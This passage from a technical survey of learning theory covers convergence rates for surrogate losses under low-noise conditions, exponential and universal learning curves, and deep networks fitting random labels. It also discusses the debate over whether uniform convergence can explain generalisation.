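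In finite dimensions, the surrogate estimation error of a curved loss over a convex class is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. If the surrogate approximation error is negligible, the classification rate is therefore n^(−1/(2−α)). The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Noise exponent α | Rate | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
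| 0 | n^(-1/2) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4 times as much |
| 1/2 | n^(-2/3) | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 1/n | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 2 times as much |

The learner does not need to know α, because the same minimisation of surrogate loss achieves whichever rate the distribution allows.

The hinge loss reaches the same rate even though it is not curved. For scores between −1 and 1, its excess loss has mean E[|2η − 1| · |f − f*|] and second moment E[(f − f*)²], where f* takes the values 1 and −1. Low noise therefore gives the variance bound with β = α, as it does for the 0-1 loss. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) states this bound for neural networks. If F contains f*, the excess surrogate risk falls like n^(−1/(2−α)) up to logarithms, and the excess 0-1 risk falls at the same rate because the ψ-transform is linear. The two losses have the same exponent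 at every α, which further weakens the claim that support vector machines approach the Bayes risk faster.

These rates apply to small classes. Bartlett and colleagues prove a surrogate bound of order n^(−(V+2)/(2V+2)) for the weighted votes that AdaBoost learns, when the total weight is limited and the base classifiers have VC dimension V. With V = 10, this is n^(−0.55), so curvature improves the n^(-1/2) rate only slightly. The classification rate is then n^(−0.27) at α = 0 and n^(−0.55) at α = 1.

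The approximation error can also shrink with n instead of being zero from the start. In *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, Steinwart and Scovel combine the noise condition with the assumption from the previous section that A(λ) is at most a constant times λ^β, where β now measures how well the kernel's functions approximate the lowest hinge risk. For very smooth kernels, the exponent of n in their classification rate is close to

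2β / ((1 + β)(2 − α))

At β = 1/2, this gives n^(-1/3) without a noise assumption and n^(-2/3) at α = 1.

For Gaussian kernels, they replace the assumption about A(λ) with a geometric one. It requires the average of |2η(x) − 1|, weighted by exp(−τ²/t), to shrink like a power of t, where τ is the distance from x to the region where the other label is more likely. Unlike the condition printed in Fiedler's paper, this one can hold for useful distributions, because the weights away from the boundary vanish as t falls. Some distributions that satisfy it have rates arbitrarily close to 1/n, even though no function in the kernel's space attains the lowest hinge risk.

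A learner can also reduce label noise by collecting several independent labels for each example and taking the majority. If η = 0.6, the majority of 11 labels is +1 about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels about 98%. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that when noise is low, such aggregation makes the bound from surrogate to classification risk linear over some range. With enough labels per example, aggregation can make an inconsistent surrogate nearly consistent. However, a fixed labelling budget then covers fewer inputs.

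### A simulation of the surrogate rates

Bartlett and colleagues tested the surrogate rates on simulated data with ten inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. Only the first input, x₁, affected the label. The probability of a +1 label rose from 1/4 at x₁ = −1 to 3/4 at x₁ = 1, and a parameter controlled how flat the curve was near 1/2. The class F contained linear functions with non-negative weights summing to at most 1.

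They used the losses

φ(m) = constant − 2m + |m|^p

with p = 1.5, 2 and 3.5. At p = 2 this is the squared loss. For p above 2, the loss is flatter near zero, and the variance bound holds only with β = 2/p. The predicted surrogate rate is then n^(−p/(2(p−1))), while for p up to 2 it is 1/n. On a plot of log excess risk against log n, the predicted slopes are therefore −1, −1 and −0.7.

For sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, they drew 25 data sets each, minimised the surrogate loss and computed the true risks by numerical integration. At p = 1.5 and p = 2, the slopes matched the prediction extremely well once n was large enough. At p = 3.5 the match was less exact, but they judged the results compatible with −0.7 given the scatter. Repeating the experiment with other noise exponents gave similar results, as the theory predicts for surrogate risk. The excess classification risk also always stayed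 below the limit set by the ψ-transform, as a theorem guarantees.

The published plots show only surrogate risk, so they are evidence for the effect of curvature but do not test the noise exponent. They also come from a nearly ideal case, because the best scoring function is almost linear. For the squared loss, the approximation error is only about 0.00005, roughly a tenth of the estimation error at n = 10,000, so the curve does not level off by that point.

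The ψ-transform of these losses is of order θ^(p/(p−1)), so a flatter loss has a slower surrogate rate but a better conversion to classification error. Combining the surrogate rate with the conversion gives the following exponents of 1/n for the guaranteed classification rate, again assuming negligible approximation error.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
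| p = 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| p = 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Without a noise assumption, the two effects cancel for every p ≥ 2. With low noise, the harm from flatness outweighs the benefit. The squared loss has the best guarantee, or ties for it, in every column.

### Zero loss and exponential rates

If some function in F has zero surrogate risk, the variance bound holds without curvature or a noise condition. The square of a loss between 0 and b is at most b times the loss, so E[g²] ≤ b r and β = 1. For small classes, this gives the log n/n rate, which the uniform-convergence argument does not give. For the 0-1 loss, assuming that some function in F has zero risk is the same as assuming zero-error realisability.

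*Local Rademacher Complexities* also covers the cases in between. If L is the lowest risk in F, the estimation error is at most a constant times √(Lr*) + r*, where r* is of order V log(n/V)/n for a class of VC dimension V. Ignoring constants, with V = 10 and n = 10,000, r* is 0.007 and the sum is 0.033 at L = 0.1, 0.010 at L = 0.001 and 0.007 at L = 0. Apart from the logarithm, the bound has the same form as the lower bounds of Devroye and Lugosi.

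Classification error can fall to the Bayes risk faster than 1/n, because it reaches that risk once every score has the right sign, even if the scores are far from their best values. Earlier proofs of exponential rates combined this fact with a hard margin condition on the noise, which requires |2η(x) − 1| to be at least some η₀ > 0 everywhere. Under this condition, a learner that estimates 2η − 1 to within η₀ at every input gets all the signs right. This approach does not suit the hinge loss, because its best score is the sign of 2η − 1 rather than its value.

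*A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* proves an exponential rate for the hinge loss without the hard margin condition, assuming only that the noise condition holds for some q above zero. The proof relies on functions with bounded slope. If such a function has the wrong sign at one input, its scores are also poor at nearby inputs. If those inputs have enough probability, the excess hinge risk must exceed a fixed threshold. A function whose excess risk is below the threshold therefore has no wrong signs.

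For example, let the inputs be uniform on the intervals from −1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, with true labels given by the sign of x and 10% label noise. A function with slope at most 10 and the wrong sign at some input has an excess hinge risk of at least 0.022. Once the learner's excess hinge risk falls below 0.022, its classification risk equals the Bayes risk.

The probability of staying above the threshold falls exponentially with n, by the same concentration inequality as in the n^(-1/2) bound. Cabannes and Vigogna conclude that the expected excess classification risk is at most 2e^(−cn) for some constant c > 0. But c can be tiny. In the example, even if we ignore the size of the class, the inequality gives about 2e^(−n/16,000), which falls below 1 only after about 11,000 examples. In their experiments with Gaussian kernels, two of the four problems showed an exponential decline, while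 the two harder problems did not yet show one after a thousand examples.

The theorem also assumes that some function in the class has excess hinge risk below half the threshold. By the argument above, this function has the same signs as the Bayes classifier, so the assumption is stronger than classifier realisability. It is weaker than surrogate realisability because the class need not come arbitrarily close to R_φ*.

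For a suitable kernel, the assumption holds whenever a gap separates the regions where each label is more likely. Cabannes and Vigogna consider such a gap typical of curated image collections, because any gradual change from a truck to a horse passes through images that never occur in the data. This is plausible for trucks and horses, but any finite collection has gaps between its images, so we cannot infer from the collection alone that the underlying distribution has a gap.

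Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, extend such results to deep networks trained with the squared loss. If η is smooth enough, the rate approaches 1/n under the ordinary noise condition. Under the hard margin condition, it can be n^(−a) for arbitrarily large a. They also prove an exponential rate when the labels are noisy predictions of a teacher network that the learner's class contains. Their lower bounds show that the polynomial rates are close to optimal for q of 2 or more.

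Smoothness matters as much as low noise here. For networks trained with the hinge loss, Tepakbong and colleagues cite an earlier bound with exponent s(q + 1)/(s(q + 2) + d), where s measures the smoothness of η and d is the number of inputs. With d = 10, s = 1 and q = 1, the rate is n^(−2/13), much slower than n^(-1/2) despite a noise exponent of 1/2. The rate approaches 1/n only as q grows. The new theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient methods do not guarantee for deep networks.

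## One fixed distribution: learning curves that beat the worst-case rate

In the n^(-1/2) worst case, the hardest distribution can change with the sample size. A learner who keeps collecting data from one source faces a single distribution, and its excess classification risk often falls much faster, sometimes exponentially.

Take a coin with fixed bias ε = 0.05, so that P(Y=1) = 0.55. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority vote picks the less likely label with probability at most

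exp(−2nε²)

The probability of picking the wrong label is at most 0.0067 at n = 1,000 and about 10^(−11) at n = 5,000. Picking the wrong label adds 0.1 to the error rate, so the expected excess risk at n = 1,000 is at most 0.00067. The worst case over all coins is about 0.17/√n, or 0.0054 at n = 1,000, but it occurs for a coin with a bias of only 0.012.

The coin with ε = 0.05 is the hardest one at about n = 57, where its expected excess risk is 0.023. Its learning curve touches the worst-case curve there and then falls below it. Every other bias touches the worst-case curve at a different n. The n^(-1/2) curve is therefore the upper edge of a family of exponential curves, and no single coin's learning curve follows it.

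### Universal and uniform rates

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such curves in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. They say a learner has the universal rate R(n) if, for every distribution, there are constants C and c such that the expected excess risk is at most C · R(cn) for every n. Only C and c may depend on the distribution. A uniform rate, the kind in most of the earlier sections, requires the same constants for every distribution.

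For the two constant classifiers, the uniform rate is n^(-1/2) and the universal rate is e^(−n), where the constants in the bound Ce^(−cn) can depend on the coin. The coin with ε = 0.05 has C = 0.1 and c = 0.005. For the coin with ε = 0.005, c is only 0.00005. No positive c works for all coins.

Bousquet and colleagues argue that universal rates are closer to what practitioners measure. Practitioners plot a learning curve by training on larger and larger samples from the same source. To observe a uniform rate, they would have to repeat this for many sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size.

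They prove that under zero-error realisability, the best universal rate for a class with at least three classifiers is e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow, so no such class has a best rate of 1/n². "Arbitrarily slow" means that some learner converges on every distribution, but no rate holds for all of them. For any function tending to zero, however slowly, every learner has a distribution on which its risk is at least of that order infinitely often. Their version of zero-error realisability is slightly weaker than the one used so far, because it only requires classifiers in F to come arbitrarily close to zero risk.

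### Minimising mistakes when the labels have no noise

Empirical risk minimisation, which picks a classifier with the fewest training mistakes, may not be the best learner for a class. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, classified its rates under zero-error realisability, assuming the learner picks the worst of the classifiers that fit the sample perfectly. If the method converges at all, its rate is e^(−n), 1/n, log n/n or arbitrarily slow.

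The rate is exponential exactly when the class is finite. If every imperfect classifier has risk at least γ, each classifies all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − γ)^n.

The thresholds on the whole numbers, which predict +1 from some number t upwards, have a rate of 1/n. The difficult case is when every true label is −1. No threshold is exactly right, but large ones come arbitrarily close. At worst, the learner puts the threshold just above the largest number in the sample, and then errs whenever the next example is larger. By symmetry, the probability of error is at most 1/(n + 1). If each number j has probability 2^(−j), the probability of error is about 0.72/n.

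Singletons, which predict +1 on exactly one whole number, have a rate of log n/n. If all true labels are again −1, the learner can choose any number missing from the sample. With 1,000 equally likely numbers, it takes about 6,900 examples for the expected count of missing numbers to drop to one. Choosing a missing number then gives a risk of 0.001, which is about seven times 1/n. A single distribution can contain infinitely many such groups of numbers, each larger than the last, so that this delay recurs at ever larger sample sizes.

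Learning can be arbitrarily slow when the inputs are divided into groups, with 2^i inputs in group i, and each classifier predicts +1 on at least half of one group and −1 everywhere else. Suppose all true labels are −1 and group i has total probability 1/(i(i + 1)), spread evenly over its inputs. After 1,000 examples, at least half of the 2,048 inputs in group 11 are missing from the sample. A classifier that predicts +1 on the missing inputs fits the data perfectly and has a risk of at least 0.0038. After a million examples, a classifier that does the same in group 21 still has a risk of 0.0011. The risk falls even more slowly if the group probabilities decrease more gradually.

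Hanneke and Xu trace these differences to three kinds of infinite sequence. A class has an infinite eluder sequence if there are labelled inputs x₁, x₂, … such that, for every k, some classifier in the class matches the labels of all inputs before x_k but not the label of x_k. Thresholds on the whole numbers have such a sequence, with every label equal to −1. So does every other infinite class, which rules out an exponential rate for all of them.

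A star-eluder sequence consists of blocks containing 1, 2, 3, ... inputs. For each input in a block, some classifier in the class matches the target labels on all earlier blocks and on the rest of that block, but differs at that input. The class of singletons has such a sequence. The class of thresholds does not, because a threshold that changes one label to +1 also changes the labels of all larger numbers. A class with such a sequence has a rate of log n/n or slower.

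In a VC-eluder sequence, the classifiers that match the labels on all earlier blocks can label the next block in every possible way. Such a sequence exists exactly when the VC dimension is infinite, and it makes the rate arbitrarily slow.

In all three infinite examples, the slow rate comes from the method, not the class. For thresholds on the whole numbers, a learner can put the threshold at the smallest number it has seen with label +1, and predict −1 everywhere if there is none. For singletons and groups, it can predict +1 only on inputs it has seen with label +1. Both rules have exponential rates.

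### Minimising mistakes when the labels are noisy

In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) dropped the assumption of zero error and measured the excess risk over the best classifier in F. The rate is e^(−n) for finite classes, o(n^(-1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow, or worse, for classes of infinite VC dimension.

For a finite class of N classifiers, let γ be the gap between the lowest risk in F and the next-lowest value. The learner can choose a classifier that is not among the best only if some training error differs from the true risk by at least γ/2. The expected excess risk is therefore at most

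2N e^(−nγ²/2)

For the coin, γ is 0.1 and the exponent is the same as in the direct calculation. The argument holds even if F doesn't contain the Bayes classifier, and it holds for any amount of label noise.

The notation o(n^(-1/2)) means that √n times the excess risk tends to zero on every distribution. No faster rate holds for all distributions. Even for n^(-1/2)/ln ln n, there is a distribution whose excess risk exceeds it for infinitely many n.

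The upper bound starts from uniform convergence, which shows that f̂ is nearly as good as the best classifier in F. When F has finite VC dimension V, classifiers whose risk approaches the minimum must also come to agree with some optimal or almost optimal classifier on nearly all inputs. If the two disagree with probability σ², the difference between their training errors fluctuates by about √(σ² V ln(1/σ²)/n). Since σ² tends to zero, this fluctuation shrinks faster than n^(-1/2). The noise conditions of the previous section specify how quickly σ² falls, but here no rate is assumed, and σ² may fall slowly, depending on the distribution.

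For the lower bound, Hanneke and Xu place infinitely many coins along an eluder sequence in a single distribution. They choose the biases so that each coin is hard at a different sample size. A coin with probability p is tossed about pn times, so by the earlier calculation it can add at most about 0.17√(p/n) to the excess risk. The coins' probabilities must sum to 1, so the probabilities of later coins tend to zero and the curve falls faster than n^(-1/2). However, these probabilities can tend to zero as slowly as one likes.

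### Rates that depend on the Bayes classifier

An infinite class can still have an exponential rate on some distributions. Hanneke and Xu tried to predict which ones by sorting distributions into groups. Grouping them by the best classifier in F does not work well, because a distribution can have two classifiers tied for best, one with many close competitors in F and the other with none.

Grouping distributions by their Bayes classifier gives a simpler result. For all distributions with a given Bayes classifier, minimising mistakes has an exponential rate if F has no infinite eluder sequence labelled by that classifier. If F has such a sequence but no VC-eluder sequence labelled by that classifier, the rate is o(n^(-1/2)). If F has a VC-eluder sequence labelled by that classifier, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

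For example, let F contain the singletons on the whole numbers and the classifier that always predicts +1. The theorem gives the following rates for four Bayes classifiers.

| Bayes classifier predicts +1 on | In F? | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every number | Yes | e^(−n) |
| Every number except 7 | No | e^(−n) |
| Only 7 | Yes | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| Even numbers | No | o(n^(-1/2)) |

Classifier realisability therefore does not determine the rate, which depends on whether F contains classifiers that match the Bayes classifier on longer and longer lists of inputs before differing from it. If the Bayes classifier predicts +1 on every number except 7, F contains no such classifiers, because a singleton can match at most one of the +1 labels. If it predicts +1 only on 7, F does contain them, because singletons can match any number of the −1 labels.

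These rates hold for the whole group of distributions, and an individual distribution may have a faster rate. Hanneke and Xu later restate the theorem as if it gave the exact rate for each distribution separately. That is too strong, because a distribution on one input, such as the coin, has a learning curve that falls exponentially for every hypothesis class.

### The best possible learner

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found that the best universal rates without the zero-error assumption are e^(−n), e^(−o(n)), o(n^(-1/2)) and arbitrarily slow. The rate e^(−o(n)) is nearly exponential. For any ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/ln n, some learner achieves e^(−ψ(n)), but none achieves e^(−n) on every distribution.

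Finite classes again have the rate e^(−n). Infinite classes differ in whether they have an infinite Littlestone tree. Each node of this tree is an input with two branches, one for each label, and for every finite path, some classifier in F matches the labels along it. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite tree, which works like a binary search. The first node is 1/2, the next two are 1/4 and 3/4, and there is always another point to test. For thresholds on the whole numbers, a label of +1 at m leaves only finitely many possible thresholds, so that branch must end.

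The best rate is e^(−o(n)) for infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree. It is o(n^(-1/2)) for classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree. In a VCL tree, the nodes at successive levels contain 1, 2, 3 and more inputs, and each node has a branch for every way of labelling its inputs. Classes with an infinite VCL tree, such as all functions on the whole numbers, have arbitrarily slow rates.

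| Class | Minimising mistakes, zero error | Minimising mistakes, any distribution | Best learner, zero error | Best learner, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three classifiers | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Singletons on whole numbers | log n/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| At least half of one group | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
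| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| All functions on whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

Label noise rules out an exact exponential rate for infinite classes because a noisy sample can look the same as a clean one from another distribution. Hanneke and Moran give the inputs x₁, x₂, … of an eluder sequence probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and flip each label with a fixed probability, say 0.1. For each i, they compare this distribution with a second one, in which the correct label at x_i is reversed and the labels from x_i onwards are clean. With n examples, at most about 4n/2^i usually come from x_i or later. The chance that their noisy labels all match the clean labels of the second distribution is then at least 0.1^(4n/2^i).

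When this happens, a learner that would succeed on the clean distribution gets x_i wrong on the noisy one. Up to constant factors, its excess risk is therefore eventually at least e^(−0.009n), taking i = 10, and at least e^(−0.0000088n), taking i = 20. No single exponential rate stays above all these bounds. The noise exponent is 1 here, so nearly random labels are not the cause.

The upper bound uses an online learner that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of labels that F can match, provided F has no infinite Littlestone tree. Noisy labels may not match any classifier in F, so Hanneke and Moran's algorithm splits part of the data into batches and tries every possible labelling of each batch, one of which agrees with the Bayes classifier. The algorithm then uses held-out data to choose among the resulting rules and takes a majority vote across batches. This proves that the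 rate is possible, but the method is impractical because a batch of 50 examples has about 10^15 labellings.

This part of the algorithm handles distributions on which F attains or approaches the Bayes risk. Other distributions are easier under this measure of success, because the learner may return classifiers outside F, so a consistent method, one whose risk approaches the Bayes risk on every distribution, eventually beats everything in F. The difficult case here is therefore the one where F contains the Bayes classifier, although the surrogate argument needed a version of this as an assumption.

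### Constants that nobody knows

We cannot calculate from a universal rate how much data is enough, because C and c depend on the unknown distribution. For a finite class of 1,000 classifiers with a gap of γ = 0.001, the bound 2N e^(−nγ²/2) falls below 1 only after about 15 million examples. With a gap of 0.1, it does so after about 1,500.

For classes of finite VC dimension, the uniform n^(-1/2) bound still limits the error in the meantime. Classes of infinite VC dimension have no such bound, even those with a nearly exponential best rate, such as the class of groups. Hanneke and Xu (2024) also derive constants that do not depend on the distribution for some classes, but the resulting bounds hold only beyond a sample size that does depend on it.

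### What carries over to surrogate losses

These classifications all concern the 0-1 loss. Hanneke and Xu list logistic regression and support vector machines among the methods based on empirical minimisation, but these two methods minimise a surrogate loss, so the theorems do not give their rates. There seems to be no comparable classification for surrogate minimisers. The "universal growth rate" of Mao and colleagues is the square-root relationship between surrogate and classification risk for smooth losses, not a rate in n.

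Some of the same behaviour occurs with surrogates. On a fixed coin, every calibrated loss gives the majority vote, so the excess classification risk falls exponentially, but the excess surrogate risk may not. At ε = 0.05, the expected excess hinge risk is at most 0.2 exp(−2nε²), while the expected excess squared risk is 0.99/n. At n = 5,000 the excess squared risk is 0.0002, which the ψ-transform converts into a bound of 0.014 on the excess classification risk. The actual value is about 10^(−12) or less. A classification of surrogate rates would therefore have to depend on the loss, and converting those rates with ψ could miss an exponential decline in excess classification risk.

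For infinite classes, the closest counterpart to the o(n^(-1/2)) theorem is the earlier result that, in a Donsker class with a unique minimiser, the excess risk typically falls faster than n^(-1/2). Bousquet and colleagues also cite exponential rates for stochastic gradient descent and kernel methods, but these rates require margin assumptions about the distribution.

If F is finite and the loss is bounded, the gap argument also applies to surrogate risk, so f̂ reaches the lowest surrogate risk in F with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. Without surrogate realisability, the function with the lowest surrogate risk can have a higher error rate than others in F. In the earlier class of four functions on two inputs, the error rate of the squared-loss minimiser approaches 0.5 exponentially fast, although F contains the Bayes classifier.

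## A deep network that can fit random labels: when the class is large enough to make realisability plausible

A neural network with millions of weights can approximate a very wide range of scoring functions, so surrogate realisability is more plausible for it than for a linear classifier. But this flexibility can also let it fit arbitrary labels, and the uniform-convergence argument then gives no useful bound on its error on new examples.

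*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) concludes that theory seems able to rule out overfitting or underfitting, but not both. Its example uses functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 fit both f(x) = x and a cubic with f(0) = 9. The two functions belong to different classes, each containing 361 functions, so a uniform-convergence bound based on class size is the same for both and gives no reason to prefer either.

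### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much standard image classifiers could memorise. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks with the same settings. The images then carried no information about the labels, so no classifier could beat chance on new examples.

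The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes and 10,000 test images. These runs used no data augmentation or weight decay, and every network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
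| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. With dropout and weight decay, two common ways of discouraging memorisation, it still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

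These results make the Rademacher bound for the whole class vacuous. With two labels, if the class can fit almost any random labelling, its Rademacher complexity is about 1, the largest possible value. The complexity of the 0-1 losses is half as large, but symmetrisation doubles it back to about 1, so the bound on the error rate is the training error plus about 1.

The complexity also depends only on the images, so a bound built from it is the same for the true labels, where the small Inception network misclassifies 14% of test images, and for the random labels, where it misclassifies 90%. Because the bound has to hold for the random labels, it is too loose to be useful for the true ones.

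A network need not be deep to fit every labelling. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. They choose a direction a in which all the projections ⟨a, x_i⟩ differ, and number the examples from the smallest projection to the largest. The network is

f(x) = Σ w_j max(0, ⟨a, x⟩ − b_j)

where b_1 lies below the first projection and each later b_j lies between two neighbouring ones. The first example activates only the first unit, the second example only the first two, and so on. One can therefore choose w_1 to fit the first example, then w_2 to fit the second without disturbing the first, and continue to the end. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images in the experiment, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

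However, fitting every sample does not guarantee surrogate realisability. The output of this two-layer network depends on x only through a single projection, so the network can fit any finite sample labelled by a rule such as the sign of x₁x₂, but it cannot match that rule on all inputs.

Label noise creates a further problem for networks that fit their training data exactly. Suppose noise flips each label with probability 0.1, and the network drives the logistic loss on the sample close to zero. No function has a true logistic risk below R_φ* = 0.33, so the true risk of f̂ exceeds its training risk by about 0.33 or more, however large n is, and the largest gap over any class that contains f̂ is at least as big. The classification error of f̂ may still be close to the Bayes risk, but we cannot prove this from uniform convergence of the surrogate risk.

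The experiment leaves open whether a smaller class would work for the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why such a class would have to depend on the distribution. If training could reach only simple networks whatever the data, the training error on random labels would have been high, but the network fit them. The class could, for example, include only the networks that training reaches when the labels are real.

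One could also limit the size of the weights, but a smaller norm does not always mean a lower error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted a kernel method exactly to the MNIST handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. For inputs of equal length, a bound proportional to the norm would be almost twice as large for the better classifier.

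### The functions that training reaches

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that norm-based bounds can get worse with more data. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until it classified 99% of the training set with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the sample size, but two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^(0.68) because their norms increased with n. The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples.

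They then proved that in some problems no choice of class makes a two-sided uniform bound useful, even one containing only functions that training reaches. In their linear example, each input has two parts. The first part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so this part alone determines the label. The second part, z, is noise with D Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The learner starts with zero weights and adds y_i x_i for each training example (x_i, y_i). The final weights are 2nu on the first part and Σ y_i z_i on the second.

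The first part of any example adds 4 to its margin. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n. The classifier errs only when this amount is below −4, which happens about 0.004% of the time. The weights contain each training example's own noise, which adds |z_i|² ≈ 32 to that example's margin. Training margins are therefore close to 36, so the training error is zero.

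If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the labels, the margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies every example. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform bound that may fail with probability δ can exclude only a fixed set of samples with total probability at most δ. If δ is at most 1/4, then with probability at least 1/2 that set contains neither the sample nor its reversal. The bound must then hold on the reversed sample for the classifier learned from the original. That classifier has true risk nearly 0 but error 1 on the reversed sample, so the two-sided bound is at least about 1.

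The earlier norm bound for linear classifiers is no better here. Once the training margins are scaled down to 1, the weights have length about √n/6 and the inputs have length about 5.7. The class term is then about 1.9 at every sample size, which is more than the hinge loss of 1 from scoring every input zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour experimentally in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs were spread uniformly over two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label identified the sphere. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly like n^(-1/2). But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the trained network misclassified all the moved points. Again, the altered sample has the same distribution as the original.

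### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

This result is weaker than the title of a LessWrong post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, suggests. In the linear example, the error on the reversed sample is far above the true risk. A guarantee only needs to rule out the opposite case, where the true risk is far above the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their proof does not apply to one-sided bounds, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that no similar result is possible for such bounds. Every classifier in the restricted class has a tiny true risk, so its true risk cannot be far above its error on any sample.

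This does not give a practical bound, because defining the restricted class requires knowing in advance that its members are good. Standard tools also tend to control both directions at once. Rademacher complexity, for example, gives the same bound for each direction because the random signs are symmetric. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that in one high-dimensional regression problem, even one-sided uniform convergence fails although learning is possible.

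Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the learned function. For any stand-in g,

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f̂)]

where R̂ is the error on the sample. Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence. In the linear example, g could keep the weights on the first part of the input and drop those on the noise. This g makes no mistakes, so the last bracket is zero and the first is about 0.00004. The first part has few coordinates, so an ordinary uniform bound covers the middle bracket.

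Negrea and colleagues use the same idea for linear regression with more features than examples, where the learner picks the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Any class that contains this solution with probability above 2/3 can have an expected two-sided gap of more than 1.5 times the noise variance, even in large samples. They take g to be the smallest weight vector that exactly fits the same examples with noiseless labels. Under suitable conditions on the features, the gap for the class of these noiseless solutions tends to zero.

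Nagarajan and Kolter had objected that a bound for a simplified classifier does not fully explain the original one. The decomposition answers this objection only if one can also bound the difference in risk between the two classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that a trained deep network consists of a simple rule plus fluctuations that rarely affect new examples. Neither paper proves this for networks trained on real images.

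Another reply is to apply uniform convergence only to functions that fit the sample exactly. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a regression problem in which ordinary uniform bounds cannot show that the learner succeeds, but a tight bound holds for functions with small norm and zero training error. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this approach to general high-dimensional linear regression with Gaussian data. These results for linear models, not deep classifiers, show that Nagarajan and Kolter's example does not rule out every use of uniform convergence.

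### Networks that grow with the sample

Statisticians have proved rates for deep classifiers by letting the network grow with n and making assumptions about the distribution. Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, assume that the inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and that η has smoothness s, which for a whole number s roughly means bounded derivatives up to order s. They also assume the earlier noise condition, in which a larger q means fewer ambiguous inputs. If f̂ minimises the hinge loss over networks of a suitable size, it achieves the rate that Tepakbong and colleagues cite:

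E[R(f̂)] − R* ≤ C (log³n / n)^(s(q+1)/(s(q+2)+d))

Here the assumption that η is smooth replaces realisability. Smoothness guarantees that a network of known size comes close enough to the Bayes classifier, so no network has to match it exactly.

The proof starts with a network that approximates η to within ξ at every input, which takes about ξ^(−d/s) nonzero weights. A final layer turns this approximation into a score that rises steeply from −1 to 1 as the approximation increases just past 1/2. The score agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever |2η − 1| is above 4ξ. At the remaining inputs, the excess hinge loss is at most 8ξ, and the noise condition limits the probability of these inputs to a constant times ξ^q. The surrogate approximation error is therefore of order ξ^(q+1).

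Low noise also gives the hinge loss the variance bound from the section on fast rates, with exponent q/(q+1). Apart from logarithms, the estimation error is then of order

(ξ^(−d/s)/n)^((q+1)/(q+2))

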